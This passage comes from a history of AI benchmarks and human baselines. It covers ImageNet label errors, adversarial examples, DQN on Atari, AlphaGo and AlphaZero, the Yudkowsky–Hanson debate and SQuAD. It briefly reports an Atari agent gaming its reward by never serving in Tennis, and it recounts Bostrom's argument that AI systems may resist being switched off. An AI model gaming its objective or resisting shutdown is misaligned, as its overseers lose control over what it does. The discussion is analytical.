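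Some conditions of this test favored the human annotators. Three of the five had helped decide which labels were correct, although they did not look at the data for six months before training. The other two had never seen the test photographs, and one of them had the highest score of all. The annotators could also spend as long as they liked on a photograph, in one case 40 minutes. Because they were dedicated and knew the test well, their scores are a poor guide to how a typical person would do.

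Models overtook the best of these five people within two years. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) compared two newer models with the best annotator on the same 1,000 photographs, after correcting some of the labels.

| | All photographs | Organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best annotator | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
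| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |

ViT-3B's lead over the annotator amounts to four photographs, too few to show more than parity. Greedy Soups led by 12, close to the largest lead that chance could explain. The models led because they did better on animals and other organisms. The annotator still did better on objects, but led Greedy Soups there by only about one photograph.

Correcting the labels also helped the models. ViT-3B had made 676 apparent mistakes on a larger set of 20,000 photographs, but when Vasudevan and colleagues checked them, 298 turned out to be correct, unclear or the fault of the original label. The paper takes its title from a case in which the model called a lump of unbaked dough a bagel, which was arguably correct. Although the model did better on average than the best annotator, about 40% of its remaining mistakes would have been obvious to anyone who knew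 the labels.

Faulty labels had been a known problem for years. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated the rate at 0.3%, based on five bad labels among Karpathy's 1,500 photographs. Later reviews found far more. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) examined 2,156 photographs that showed several objects. In 650 of them, most people chose a different main object from the official one. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer and colleagues, 2020) had people reassess proposed labels for 50,000 photographs and discarded the 3,163 that were left with no label.

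*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, November 2026) used a newer review of the same 50,000 photographs, in which people marked every noticeable object. By that standard, 11.1% of the official labels were wrong, compared with 15.7% using the labels from Beyer and colleagues. For 14% of photographs, the two reviews disagreed about whether the official label was right, a far larger share than the 0.16 percentage points that separated Microsoft's system from Karpathy.

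Guo also looked at the 1,892 photographs that 66 image classifiers all got wrong. Researchers often treat such photographs as the hardest cases left and build new benchmarks from them. Of the photographs the reviewers could decide on, 61% had a wrong label, and only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object.

Wrong labels may lower people's scores more than machines', because a network that trains on a million labels can learn the labellers' habits, including some of their mistakes, while an annotator who practises on 500 photographs has little chance to do so.

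### New photographs and adversarial examples

A model could also score well on ImageNet by fitting the peculiarities of its photographs. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Even the best models scored about 11 percentage points lower on it. The models that did best on the old photographs generally did best on the new ones too, so years of competition had produced real improvements. But the original scores overstated how well the models would do on other photographs.

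Half of the photographs in the test by Shankar and colleagues came from the new set. The five annotators' scores differed by less than one point between the original and new photographs, while the models lost between 5 and 8 points on the new ones, even under the more forgiving labels. Exact duplicates in the training data cannot explain this loss. Vasudevan and colleagues found that 797 of the original 50,000 test photographs were also in the training set, but retraining a network without these copies hardly changed its score.

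Much smaller changes can cause much larger failures if someone chooses them deliberately. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the problem in image classifiers in December 2013. A year later, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy published a simple method for producing such examples:

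altered image = image + ε × sign(gradient)

The gradient shows, for each pixel value in an image, whether raising it would increase or reduce the network's error. The attacker moves each value by a tiny amount ε in the direction that increases the error. In the best-known example, GoogLeNet recognized a panda with 57.7% confidence, but after a change too small for people to notice, it labelled the same picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

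Tiny changes can have this effect because an image contains so many numbers. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. Suppose that one unit in a network adds them up, with weights that average 0.01 in size. If an attacker changes every number by 0.007 in the harmful direction, the total moves by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.007, or about 10.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.03. Tests with ordinary photographs, or even blurry and grainy ones, would therefore almost never reveal the weakness.

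Adversarial examples show the difference between average and worst-case performance. GoogLeNet came close to a trained person on the contest's photographs, yet an attacker could make it fail on pictures that any child would recognize. Researchers later made altered images that also misled people who saw them only briefly, so human scores depend on viewing conditions too.

### DeepMind's Atari agent

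DeepMind's agent learned from its own attempts to score points, rather than from labels supplied by people as the image classifiers had. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) tested it on seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The agent received only the screen image, changes in the score, a signal when the game ended and the list of possible joystick actions. The researchers did not tell it the rules or which shapes were enemies.

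The agent, called a deep Q-network or DQN, is a convolutional network that takes in the last four screens and predicts, for each action, how many points will follow. Most of the time the agent chooses the action with the highest prediction, and occasionally it tries a random one. It then corrects its prediction toward this target:

target = points just scored + γ × (highest prediction for the next screen)

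The number γ is slightly below 1, so points count for less the later they come. Suppose the network predicts 5 points for moving left. The agent moves left, scores 1 point, and reaches a screen where the network predicts 6 points for the best action. With γ at 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.94. The prediction of 5 was too low, so the computer adjusts the weights to raise it. Samuel's checkers program had similarly corrected its score for a board based on a later one, but Samuel had to write the features himself.

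Successive screens in a game look much alike, and training a network on them in order can make it unstable. The agent therefore stored its last million steps and trained on random samples from them. DeepMind used the same design and settings for every game but trained a separate network from scratch for each one.

The 2013 agent outperformed all earlier learning programs on six of the seven games, and a human expert on three: Breakout, Enduro and Pong. The expert had practised each game for about two hours. In Pong, which is played to 21 points, this person typically lost to the console by 3 points, so the term "expert" overstated their skill, at least in that game.

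### The games tester and the world records

In February 2015, DeepMind published results for 49 games, this time compared with a professional games tester. The tester also had about two hours of practice per game, and then played without sound in rounds of up to five minutes. The agent trained on about 38 days' worth of play for each game. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the formula for comparing them:

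normalized score = 100 × (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

If random play earns 100 points in a game, the tester 1,100 and the agent 850, the agent's normalized score is 75%. DeepMind described the agent's overall level as comparable to the tester's. Kotaku Australia reported that in practice this meant more than 75% of the tester's score on more than half of the games. The agent did worse on the others, and it made almost no progress in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to complete a long series of steps before scoring anything. Later accounts have overstated the result. A textbook, *Learning to Play* (2026), describes the agent's play as equal to humans for 49 games.

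Later agents did much better by the same measure, and in 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human scores on all 57 games in a larger set. By then, other researchers had questioned whether those human scores were high enough. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) called the usual human baseline a beginner's. They looked up the world records for 58 games and found that the median record was about 4,400% on the scale where the tester's score is 100%.

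In the example above, a record of 4,400% would be 44,100 points. An agent that scored 2,100 would have twice the tester's normalized score but less than 5% of the record holder's. Similarly, Rainbow, a leading agent of the time, had a median score of about 200% of the tester's level but only 4.2% of the record level, and it beat the record in just two games.

A score 44 times as high can overstate the difference in skill, because in some games a good player can keep going almost forever and the score mainly reflects how long they played. Many record holders played for hours, while researchers usually stopped their agents after 30 minutes. But the time limit explains little of the gap, since the Rainbow agent's median score rose only from 2.6% to 2.8% of the record level when Toromanoff and colleagues retested it with stricter settings and no time limit. DeepMind's 2015 agent had matched a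 competent newcomer on many games but remained far below the best players on most.

The games also produced small examples of Wiener's problem with goals. In Tennis, an agent that plays badly loses points, so some agents learned never to serve. This kept their scores from falling, but the designers wanted them to play.

### The effect on arguments about safety

Deep Blue had caused little fear of losing control of AI, partly because it could only play chess. The Atari agent was much weaker relative to the best human players, but its designers could apply the same method to dozens of games without telling the agent how any of them worked. This mattered more to people worried about general AI than whether the agent beat the human tester.

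DeepMind's founders were worried about the risks of AI before they had any Atari results. One of them, Shane Legg, said in a 2011 interview that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century. When Google bought the company in January 2014, a month after the first Atari paper, the news site The Information reported that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board, which the founders had pushed for. Google never published a list of the board's members, so outsiders could not judge whether it had any influence.

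The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the fullest case for concern in *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014. A table in its first chapter gives the level that programs had reached in twelve games. It lists programs as superhuman at checkers, backgammon, Othello, chess, Scrabble and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which IBM's Watson had won in 2011. The table also includes Eurisko, a program that helped its designer, Douglas Lenat, win the US championship of a naval war game in 1981 with fleets so odd that the organizers changed the rules. Go was the main exception. Bostrom estimated that programs might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at the same rate, but they did so much sooner.

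Bostrom used these game-playing programs mainly to argue that human ability is not a natural stopping place for machines. He compared progress in AI to a train that might rush through "Humanville Station" without slowing down. Chess programs had improved past human level in much this way in the decade after Deep Blue's match. Bostrom did not argue that the programs were dangerous or close to general intelligence. He noted the AI effect, but he also accepted that chess had turned out to need much less intelligence than experts once supposed.

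These benchmark results are reasonable evidence about single tasks. They do not show that a machine would pass quickly through human level at everything. Chess programs improved with faster hardware and better search, but general ability may have quite different obstacles. Bostrom's argument for danger rested on other premises, that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal and that most goals would give it reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Exact scores in Scrabble or Breakout do not affect either claim.

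In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter on research priorities for AI. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, DeepMind's founders and many leading AI researchers signed it. The letter cites successes in speech recognition, image classification, autonomous vehicles, machine translation, legged locomotion and question answering. It does not mention games or claim that any system had surpassed people. It came out a few weeks before Microsoft's announcement and DeepMind's results on 49 games, so neither could have prompted it.

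The letter used these successes to argue that AI was likely to have a growing effect on society, because once a technology works well enough to sell, small improvements become valuable and attract more investment. The signatories therefore called for research to make AI systems robust and beneficial, writing that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Unlike the 2023 open letter, it did not call for a pause. The argument relied on steady progress rather than comparisons with human performance, so it would have been just as strong if Karpathy had made 50 mistakes instead of 76.

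Some prominent researchers thought the long-term fears were premature. Andrew Ng, then Baidu's chief scientist, said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. This was a fair objection to anyone who took the latest ImageNet results as a sign that superintelligence was near. It was weaker against the letter, because much of the research its signatories wanted, such as ways to verify software and protect it from attack, applied to systems already in use. Adversarial examples had recently shown that the best image classifiers needed such research.

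## Go and the dispute over sudden gains in ability, 2016–2019

Go was the main exception in Bostrom's 2014 table of games that programs had mastered. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a professional in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016. By the end of 2017, a successor had become much stronger without studying any human games. This renewed an old argument about how suddenly general AI might arrive.

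### Why Go resisted the methods that won at chess

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. The rules are simpler than those of chess, but there are far more possible games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives typical figures for both games. Chess has about 35 legal moves per turn over 80 turns, and Go has about 250 over 150 turns. That makes 35^80, or about 10^124, games of chess and 250^150, or about 10^360, games of Go.

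The size of Go was only part of the problem, since no computer could search all of chess either. Deep Blue could search a number of moves ahead and then score the position, because counting the pieces gives a fair idea of who is winning. In Go, all stones are alike, and the value of each depends on whether groups elsewhere on the board will survive. Nobody found a formula that scored Go positions well. I. J. Good, who wrote about the ultraintelligent machine, expected this in 1965, when he called the principles of Go more mysterious than those of chess and more dependent on judgment.

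From 2006, programs got around the problem with *Monte Carlo tree search*. To judge a position, the program finishes the game many times with quick, partly random moves and counts how often each side wins. This brought programs to the level of strong amateurs, but they could beat top professionals only with a head start of four or five stones.

### How AlphaGo worked

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added convolutional networks like those that had won the ImageNet contest, treating the board as a small image. DeepMind trained the networks in three stages:

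1. A *policy network* learned to predict the moves of strong human players from 30 million positions on an online Go server. It picked the move that the person had played 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system.
2. A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself, and the computer adjusted its weights to make winning moves more likely. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.
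3. A *value network* learned to predict the winner from the position alone. It memorized games when it trained on every position in them, because successive positions differ by one stone and share one result. The team therefore took 30 million positions from 30 million different games of self-play.

During a match, AlphaGo explored possible continuations thousands of times before each move. At each step it followed the move with the highest sum of two numbers, the average result of that move so far and a bonus:

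bonus ∝ P / (1 + N)

P is the probability the policy network assigns to the move, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 40% and another 2%. The first move's bonus starts 20 times as large as the second's. After 39 tries, it has shrunk to 0.40/40, or 0.01, which is half the bonus of the untried second move. The search then turns to the second move, unless the first has been producing clearly better results.

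When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's prediction with the result of one fast play-out to the end of the game. After the search, it played the move it had tried most often. The search worked better with the policy network trained to imitate people than with the stronger one trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suspected this was because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

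AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. It also beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in a formal match, about a decade earlier than many experts had expected. Fan won two of five informal games played at a faster pace. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did in its match with Kasparov. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* found no truly new insight in the algorithms and credited familiar methods, superb engineering and fairly standard hardware.

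### The Lee Sedol match and move 37

Fan held the second of nine professional ranks, so beating him did not show that AlphaGo could beat the best players. Lee, who held the top rank and had won 18 international titles, lost 4–1 to an improved version. If the two had been equally strong, AlphaGo would still have won at least four of the five games about 19% of the time, so the match alone was weak evidence that it was the better player.

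Stronger evidence came in 2017, when a new version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January and beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0 in May. If the 60 games were independent, a program with less than about a 95% chance of winning each one would have been unlikely to win them all. A 95% chance corresponds to a lead of roughly 500 Elo points. The online games were quick, which favors a computer, but the games against Ke Jie were much slower. Together, these results showed that AlphaGo Master was superhuman by the strictest baseline, the best living player, at least in ordinary play.

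The most famous moment of the Lee match was AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game, which commentators at first took for a mistake. According to Google, the chance of a person playing it was 1 in 10,000, based on DeepMind's data. That figure measures how unusual the move was, not how good. Google gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only game he won.

Move 37 was good evidence that AlphaGo did more than copy the players it had learned from. A pure imitator would almost never have chosen it, so the search and the value network must have outweighed what the program had learned from human games. It is less clear that the move won the game. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls it decisive, and as DeepMind's co-founder he had access to the program's estimates. But the professional An Younggil, who analyzed the game at the time, called Lee's reply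 exquisite and thought the lead changed hands several times afterward.

The move was also poor evidence of creativity outside Go. AlphaGo chose it from a few hundred legal moves to pursue a goal its designers had set. Hassabis similarly writes that true invention would mean devising a game as deep as Go, not just a new strategy for playing it.

After Lee's move 78, AlphaGo misjudged the position, played several poor moves and lost the game. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, suggested that the program was "superhuman with bugs". A critic replied that it was simply a bit stronger than Lee and had lost a game, as stronger players sometimes do. One loss could not settle the question, but amateurs later found ways to beat Go programs much stronger than the one Lee faced, which fits Yudkowsky's description. Lee retired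 in 2019, calling AI "an entity that cannot be defeated".

### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, described a simpler and stronger program called AlphaGo Zero. It had one network instead of two. For any position, the network gave a probability for each move and a number from −1 to 1 that predicted the result. The program began with random moves, played only against itself and, unlike earlier versions, did not need fast play-outs.

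Its training relies on the fact that a search usually finds better moves than the network suggests at first glance. The program runs 1,600 simulations before each move and records how often it tried each option, which gives a second set of probabilities, π. After the game, the computer adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce this quantity:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

- **(z − v)²** is the error in predicting the winner. The result z is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, the error is 0.8², or 0.64. A prediction of 0.9 would have cost only 0.01.
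- **−Σ π log p**, summed over all moves, is large when the network gives a low probability to moves that the search favored. Suppose that there are two moves, which the search tried 90% and 10% of the time. If the network gave each 50%, this term is 0.69. If it changes its probabilities to 80% and 20%, the term falls to 0.36, close to the minimum of 0.33 that it reaches when the two sets match.
- **c‖θ‖²** is the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a small constant (0.0001). It discourages very large weights, which tend to fit the training games too closely.

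Once the network has learned to suggest moves closer to the search's choices, the next search starts from better suggestions and finds even better moves. Samuel's checkers program had also learned by matching its own look-ahead. It could have succeeded at this by scoring something that never changes, which Samuel had to prevent. AlphaGo Zero avoids this problem because the rules of the game, not the program's own evaluation, determine z, the game's result.

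The first AlphaGo Zero trained for three days on 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee, and at the end of training it beat that version 100–0. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games.

| Version | Learned from human games | Elo rating | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, 2015 | Yes | 3,144 | 5–0 v. Fan Hui |
| AlphaGo Lee, 2016 | Yes | 3,739 | 4–1 v. Lee Sedol |
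| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | Yes | 4,858 | 60–0 v. professionals online |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days, October 2017 | No | 5,185 | 89–11 v. AlphaGo Master |

The final ratings come from games between programs, so they don't measure how far each version was ahead of people, but they do show where the improvement came from. The largest step, of 1,119 points, was from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Master. Master had the same new network design and training method as AlphaGo Zero, but it still learned from human games and used features that people had designed. In separate tests, Silver and colleagues found that using a *residual* network, in which signals can skip layers, added over 600 points, and that merging the two networks into one added about 600 more.

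AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games, was rated 327 Elo points above AlphaGo Master, which had used them. DeepMind did not isolate how much of the gain came from dropping the human games. It did train a network of the same design only to imitate human moves. That network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later abandoned some of them for new ones. It learned ladders late, although these chases across the board are among the first things beginners learn. It still relied on some human knowledge, because its designers supplied the rules, a network shaped to fit the board, and the fact that a Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing its value. It also depended on search, without which the 40-day network rated only 3,055, below the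 program that beat Fan.

### AlphaZero

Two months later, DeepMind applied the method to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described the program, AlphaZero, which used nearly the same settings for all three games but trained a separate network for each. Because chess games can be drawn, z could now also be 0. The program also no longer rotated or reflected positions.

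AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games and drew the rest. Chess programmers objected that Stockfish had a fixed minute per move and little memory for storing positions. Silver, Hubert and colleagues therefore reported a longer match in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published in *Science* in December 2018. This match allowed three hours per game and extra time for each move, and AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839.

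By the Elo formula, that result gives AlphaZero a lead of only about 52 points, partly because strong chess programs draw so often. It won 91.2% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo, and 61% of its Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. AlphaZero played no people in these tests. It is called superhuman at chess because it beat a program far stronger than any person, though grandmasters have since learned from its games.

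DeepMind used 5,000 specialized chips to generate the practice games, so the four hours of training amount to more than two years of work for a single chip. The training time given for Go also rose between the two papers, from 34 hours to 13 days. Even so, AlphaZero examined about a thousandth as many chess positions per second as Stockfish, and its designers wrote no chess strategy into it. *Learning to Play* calls it the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong.

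### Poker, Dota 2 and StarCraft II

AlphaZero needs a game in which both players see everything and a computer can simulate each move exactly. Poker and many video games hide information, so researchers used other methods for them. The results were impressive, but in each case the conditions made it hard to tell whether the program was superhuman.

In January 2017, the poker program Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four specialists over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold 'em. Both sides started every hand with the same number of chips, so neither had to manage a growing or shrinking stack. In 2019, its successor, Pluribus, played at tables of six, which is closer to how most people play. It won an average of 0.048 big blinds (the larger forced bet) per hand, with a standard error of 0.025, so its lead was slightly less than two standard errors.

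OpenAI's program for Dota 2, a game between teams of five, beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019. The teams could use only 17 of the game's 117 characters. The program received the state of the game directly as data, while the human players had to read it from a screen. It reacted in about a fifth of a second, similar to a fast human, but did not have to move a mouse. It later won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

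DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 each at the strategy game StarCraft II, in matches released in January 2019. This version could see all the visible parts of the map at once, while its opponents had to move a camera around. In battles it also acted in bursts too fast and precise for a person. One of the professionals then beat a version that had to use a camera. By October 2019, a new version with a camera and stricter limits on its actions ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official server. This fairer comparison supported the more modest conclusion that AlphaStar was better than nearly everyone but not clearly better than the best professionals.

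### The Yudkowsky–Hanson exchange

Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had debated since 2008 whether AI would "foom", their word for one system rapidly outgrowing the rest of the world. Yudkowsky started from Good's intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves its own design. Hanson thought broad ability would depend on a vast stock of knowledge and specialized parts. He expected many companies to build and trade these, which would keep any single project from getting far ahead.

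In October 2017, Yudkowsky argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that the new program favored his side for three reasons. DeepMind had discarded all the Go knowledge people had built up over centuries and got a stronger player. One laboratory had done this with a simple design, not with components from many firms. In two years, programs had gone from never having beaten a professional to being so far ahead that the contest was no longer interesting. No program had redesigned itself in that time, so Yudkowsky concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

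He accepted that AlphaGo was not a general AI. But he argued that if progress was slow and specialized even for systems with humanlike generality, a system without that generality should not have advanced as AlphaGo did. He also anticipated the objection that Go is a closed world in which a program can practice against itself, and replied that people had the same closed world and still needed centuries. He thought that anyone who expected the real world to slow AI down should state this as an assumption and watch for signs that it was wrong.

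Hanson replied that the dispute was about how one system's abilities would compare with everyone else's across tasks as varied as those of the whole economy. Computer scientists already had simple tools that outperformed people at many things, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and AlphaGo Zero was another. Most useful software combines many such tools with a lot of detail, and managing that complexity is usually the hard part. He thought progress averaged over all fields had been slow enough that human-level AI might be centuries away.

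Hanson traced their disagreement to an assumption in Yudkowsky's scenario that, once enough simple tools had been found, a few obvious combinations would handle almost everything, giving whoever found the last tool an enormous advantage. Hanson doubted this but admitted that neither view was easy to refute. He considered the human brain better evidence than a Go program because it has broad abilities and appears to be complex.

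Hanson was right that success in one game is weak evidence of broad ability. But he gave AlphaGo Zero's result too little weight, because earlier game programs had depended on the kind of accumulated detail that it did without. AlphaZero then repeated the result in chess, where people had been refining such detail for decades.

Yudkowsky's comparison of three days with several centuries is also weaker than it looks. Silver and colleagues describe human knowledge of Go as the product of millions of games, and AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million. It needed far less time than humans did, but perhaps not much less experience. A program can save time this way only if it can practice faster than real time, which is easy in Go and much harder in medicine or politics. The comparison also omits the years DeepMind's engineers spent developing the design.

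### What language models add to the dispute

Large language models are a better test of the dispute than AlphaGo Zero because they have the breadth that Hanson asked for. Their development has contradicted parts of both views.

| Question | Yudkowsky's view | Hanson's view | Language models by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What produces broad ability? | A few general methods | Many specialized parts | Mostly one general method |
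| Does accumulated human knowledge matter? | Little | A great deal | A great deal, but the models absorb it from text |
| Can one project get far ahead? | Yes | Very unlikely | Several companies have stayed close together |
| How fast does broad ability grow? | Possibly very fast | Slowly, perhaps over centuries | Very large gains within a few years |

Hanson was most clearly wrong about the need for specialized parts. A single network that learns to predict text can translate, write programs and answer legal questions, and for years such networks improved mainly because developers made them larger and gave them more data. One reader of the 2017 exchange had suggested counting it as evidence for Yudkowsky if AI systems became steadily more capable without becoming more complex. Developers have since added tools and other software around the models, but most of the systems' ability still comes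 from the models themselves. Hanson's estimate of "centuries" now looks far too long.

Yudkowsky was wrong to dismiss human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero did not need it, but language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and would know very little without it. Methods closer to AlphaZero's became important later, mainly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer much as it can check who has won a game of Go. Hassabis cites AlphaProof, which combined a language model with AlphaZero's training and search to prove mathematical statements. He also writes that the latest Gemini models use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero.

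Yudkowsky revised part of his account in 2021, in a published conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. They discussed how the gains of the previous decade had come from more computing power and general training methods, not from AI improving itself. Yudkowsky said he had focused on the most interesting way Hanson could be wrong and missed a more boring one. He still believed that a sufficiently capable AI would improve itself rapidly if people lost control of it. Ngo replied that someone who had known in 2008 that a surprising revolution was coming should have been less confident that self-improvement was the key to understanding AI risk.

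Ngo's point is fair, but it also applies to Hanson's forecasts. So far, no AI system has outgrown the rest of the world, and the leading companies have copied each other's advances quickly, as Hanson expected. The part of the dispute about Good's argument is still open, because developers have only recently begun to hand over much of AI research to AI systems.

### Why no milestone might serve as an alarm

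In the same month as the exchange, Yudkowsky published the essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. It starts with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Of those who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those with two actors who ignored it.

Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Smoke also tells people about a fire, but it doesn't give them that assurance. He predicted that AI would never produce a signal like the alarm. Many results would point to the danger, but each would be open to argument, and experts would go on saying that general AI was decades away until it was very close. People who planned to act once the danger became obvious to everyone would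 therefore wait too long.

AlphaGo fits this account reasonably well. It surprised most experts, and hundreds of millions of people heard about it, yet people still disagreed about what it meant. In its announcement, Google called the result a small but significant step and said that a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities was still a long way off.

Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, objected in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that people often respond to large risks without any single alarm. She argued that evidence builds up, respected people speak out, and worrying in public gradually becomes normal. This seems to be what happened with AI, since concern became much more respectable after 2022 though no single result persuaded everybody. But Yudkowsky's practical point still holds, because gradual persuasion helps only if there is enough time for it.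 Developers and governments can also try to agree in advance on which test results will require action. This is the idea behind capability thresholds.

### Government reactions in South Korea and China

The link between AlphaGo and government policy is clearest in South Korea. Two days after the Lee match ended, President Park Geun-hye announced about 1 trillion won ($850 million) for AI over five years. Park said the country was "ironically lucky" to have learned the importance of AI from the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late, according to Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover*. The plan included a research center near Seoul backed by Samsung, LG, Hyundai and other companies. GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research* reported that the science ministry wanted the center to be the "pivot" of the country's AI research.

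The match may have affected the timing of South Korea's AI funding more than the amount. *Nature* reported that it was unclear whether the money was new, in a passage that schwit1 quoted in the Slashdot post *South Korea Commits $863 Million To AI Research After AlphaGo 'Shock'*. The economist Park Dae-keun later told the NZ Herald that investing in AI had become a popular government catchphrase after the match, and that officials had given it little attention before.

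The evidence for China is less direct. Tens of millions of people there watched the Lee match online. When Ke Jie played AlphaGo in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017, the authorities stopped media from showing the games live. Two months later, China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Two professors who had advised the government told *The New York Times* that Lee's defeat had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment". But the government had already named AI as a priority in 2015, before AlphaGo had beaten anyone. The matches probably sped up an existing policy.

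The South Korean and Chinese governments mainly worried about falling behind other countries, and their officials saw AlphaGo as a reason to build more AI. Yudkowsky, by contrast, thought it showed how quickly people could lose control of AI.

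## Language tests and the measurement of human scores, 2018–2022

Between January 2018 and January 2021, AI systems overtook the human score on four prominent tests of English, each less than two years after its release. Two were versions of SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension. The others were GLUE and its successor, SuperGLUE, which each combine several language tasks into one score. Researchers compared these systems with crowd workers, whereas AlphaGo had to beat named champions.

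| Benchmark | Released | Human score | Machine score above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | June 2016 | 82.3% | 82.65%, January 2018 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | June 2018 | 86.8% | 87.1%, March 2019 |
| GLUE | April 2018 | 87.1 | 88.4, by July 2019 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 89.8 | 90.3, January 2021 |

The systems improved enormously over this period. How they compared with people is much less clear, because the human scores were often rough estimates.

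### SQuAD and the reading headlines

For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had crowd workers write 107,785 questions about passages from 536 Wikipedia articles. Every answer is a stretch of words in the passage. For example, one passage explains that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

SQuAD has two scoring rules. *Exact match* gives credit only if the system picks the same words as one of the reference answers. *F1* gives partial credit for overlap. Suppose that the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system answers "monsoon trough". Exact match gives it zero. Ignoring "the", both of the system's words are correct, but it found only two of the four reference words, so

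F1 = 2 × (1 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67

At least three workers answered each test question. Rajpurkar and colleagues treated one worker's answer as the human attempt and the others as the reference answers. Most human "mistakes" were disagreements over unimportant words. People were also at a disadvantage because their answers were compared with one fewer reference answer than a machine's.

Human scores on the same test varied widely with the method of measurement. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a similar test on news articles, reported a human F1 of 80.7% on SQuAD, while SQuAD's creators had measured 90.5%. The best published program at the time scored 77.8%, about 3 points below the first figure and 13 below the second.

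*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives human scores on SQuAD 1.1 of 82.304% for exact match and 91.221% for F1. In January 2018, Microsoft's system scored 82.650% on exact match and Alibaba's scored 82.440%. *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, published on Alibaba's news site Alizila, called the result a first for machines. Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) described the test as having more than 100,000 questions, but most of those were for training.

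The test had roughly 10,000 questions, so the standard error of these scores is about 0.4 percentage points. Both systems were therefore level with the human score on exact match, but more than two points below it on F1. The fact-checking organization Full Fact (2018) called the result "an academic milestone not a practical one".

SQuAD 2.0 added questions that the passage does not answer, so a system could no longer assume that the only date in a passage answered a "when" question. The human score was now based on a majority vote among about five workers. According to Gradient Flow's *An intuitive overview of recent advances in automated reading comprehension, Part I*, systems passed the new human score within nine months. By June 2021 the top system on Stanford University's leaderboard had an exact-match score of 90.9%, about four points above the human score.

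### GLUE and SuperGLUE

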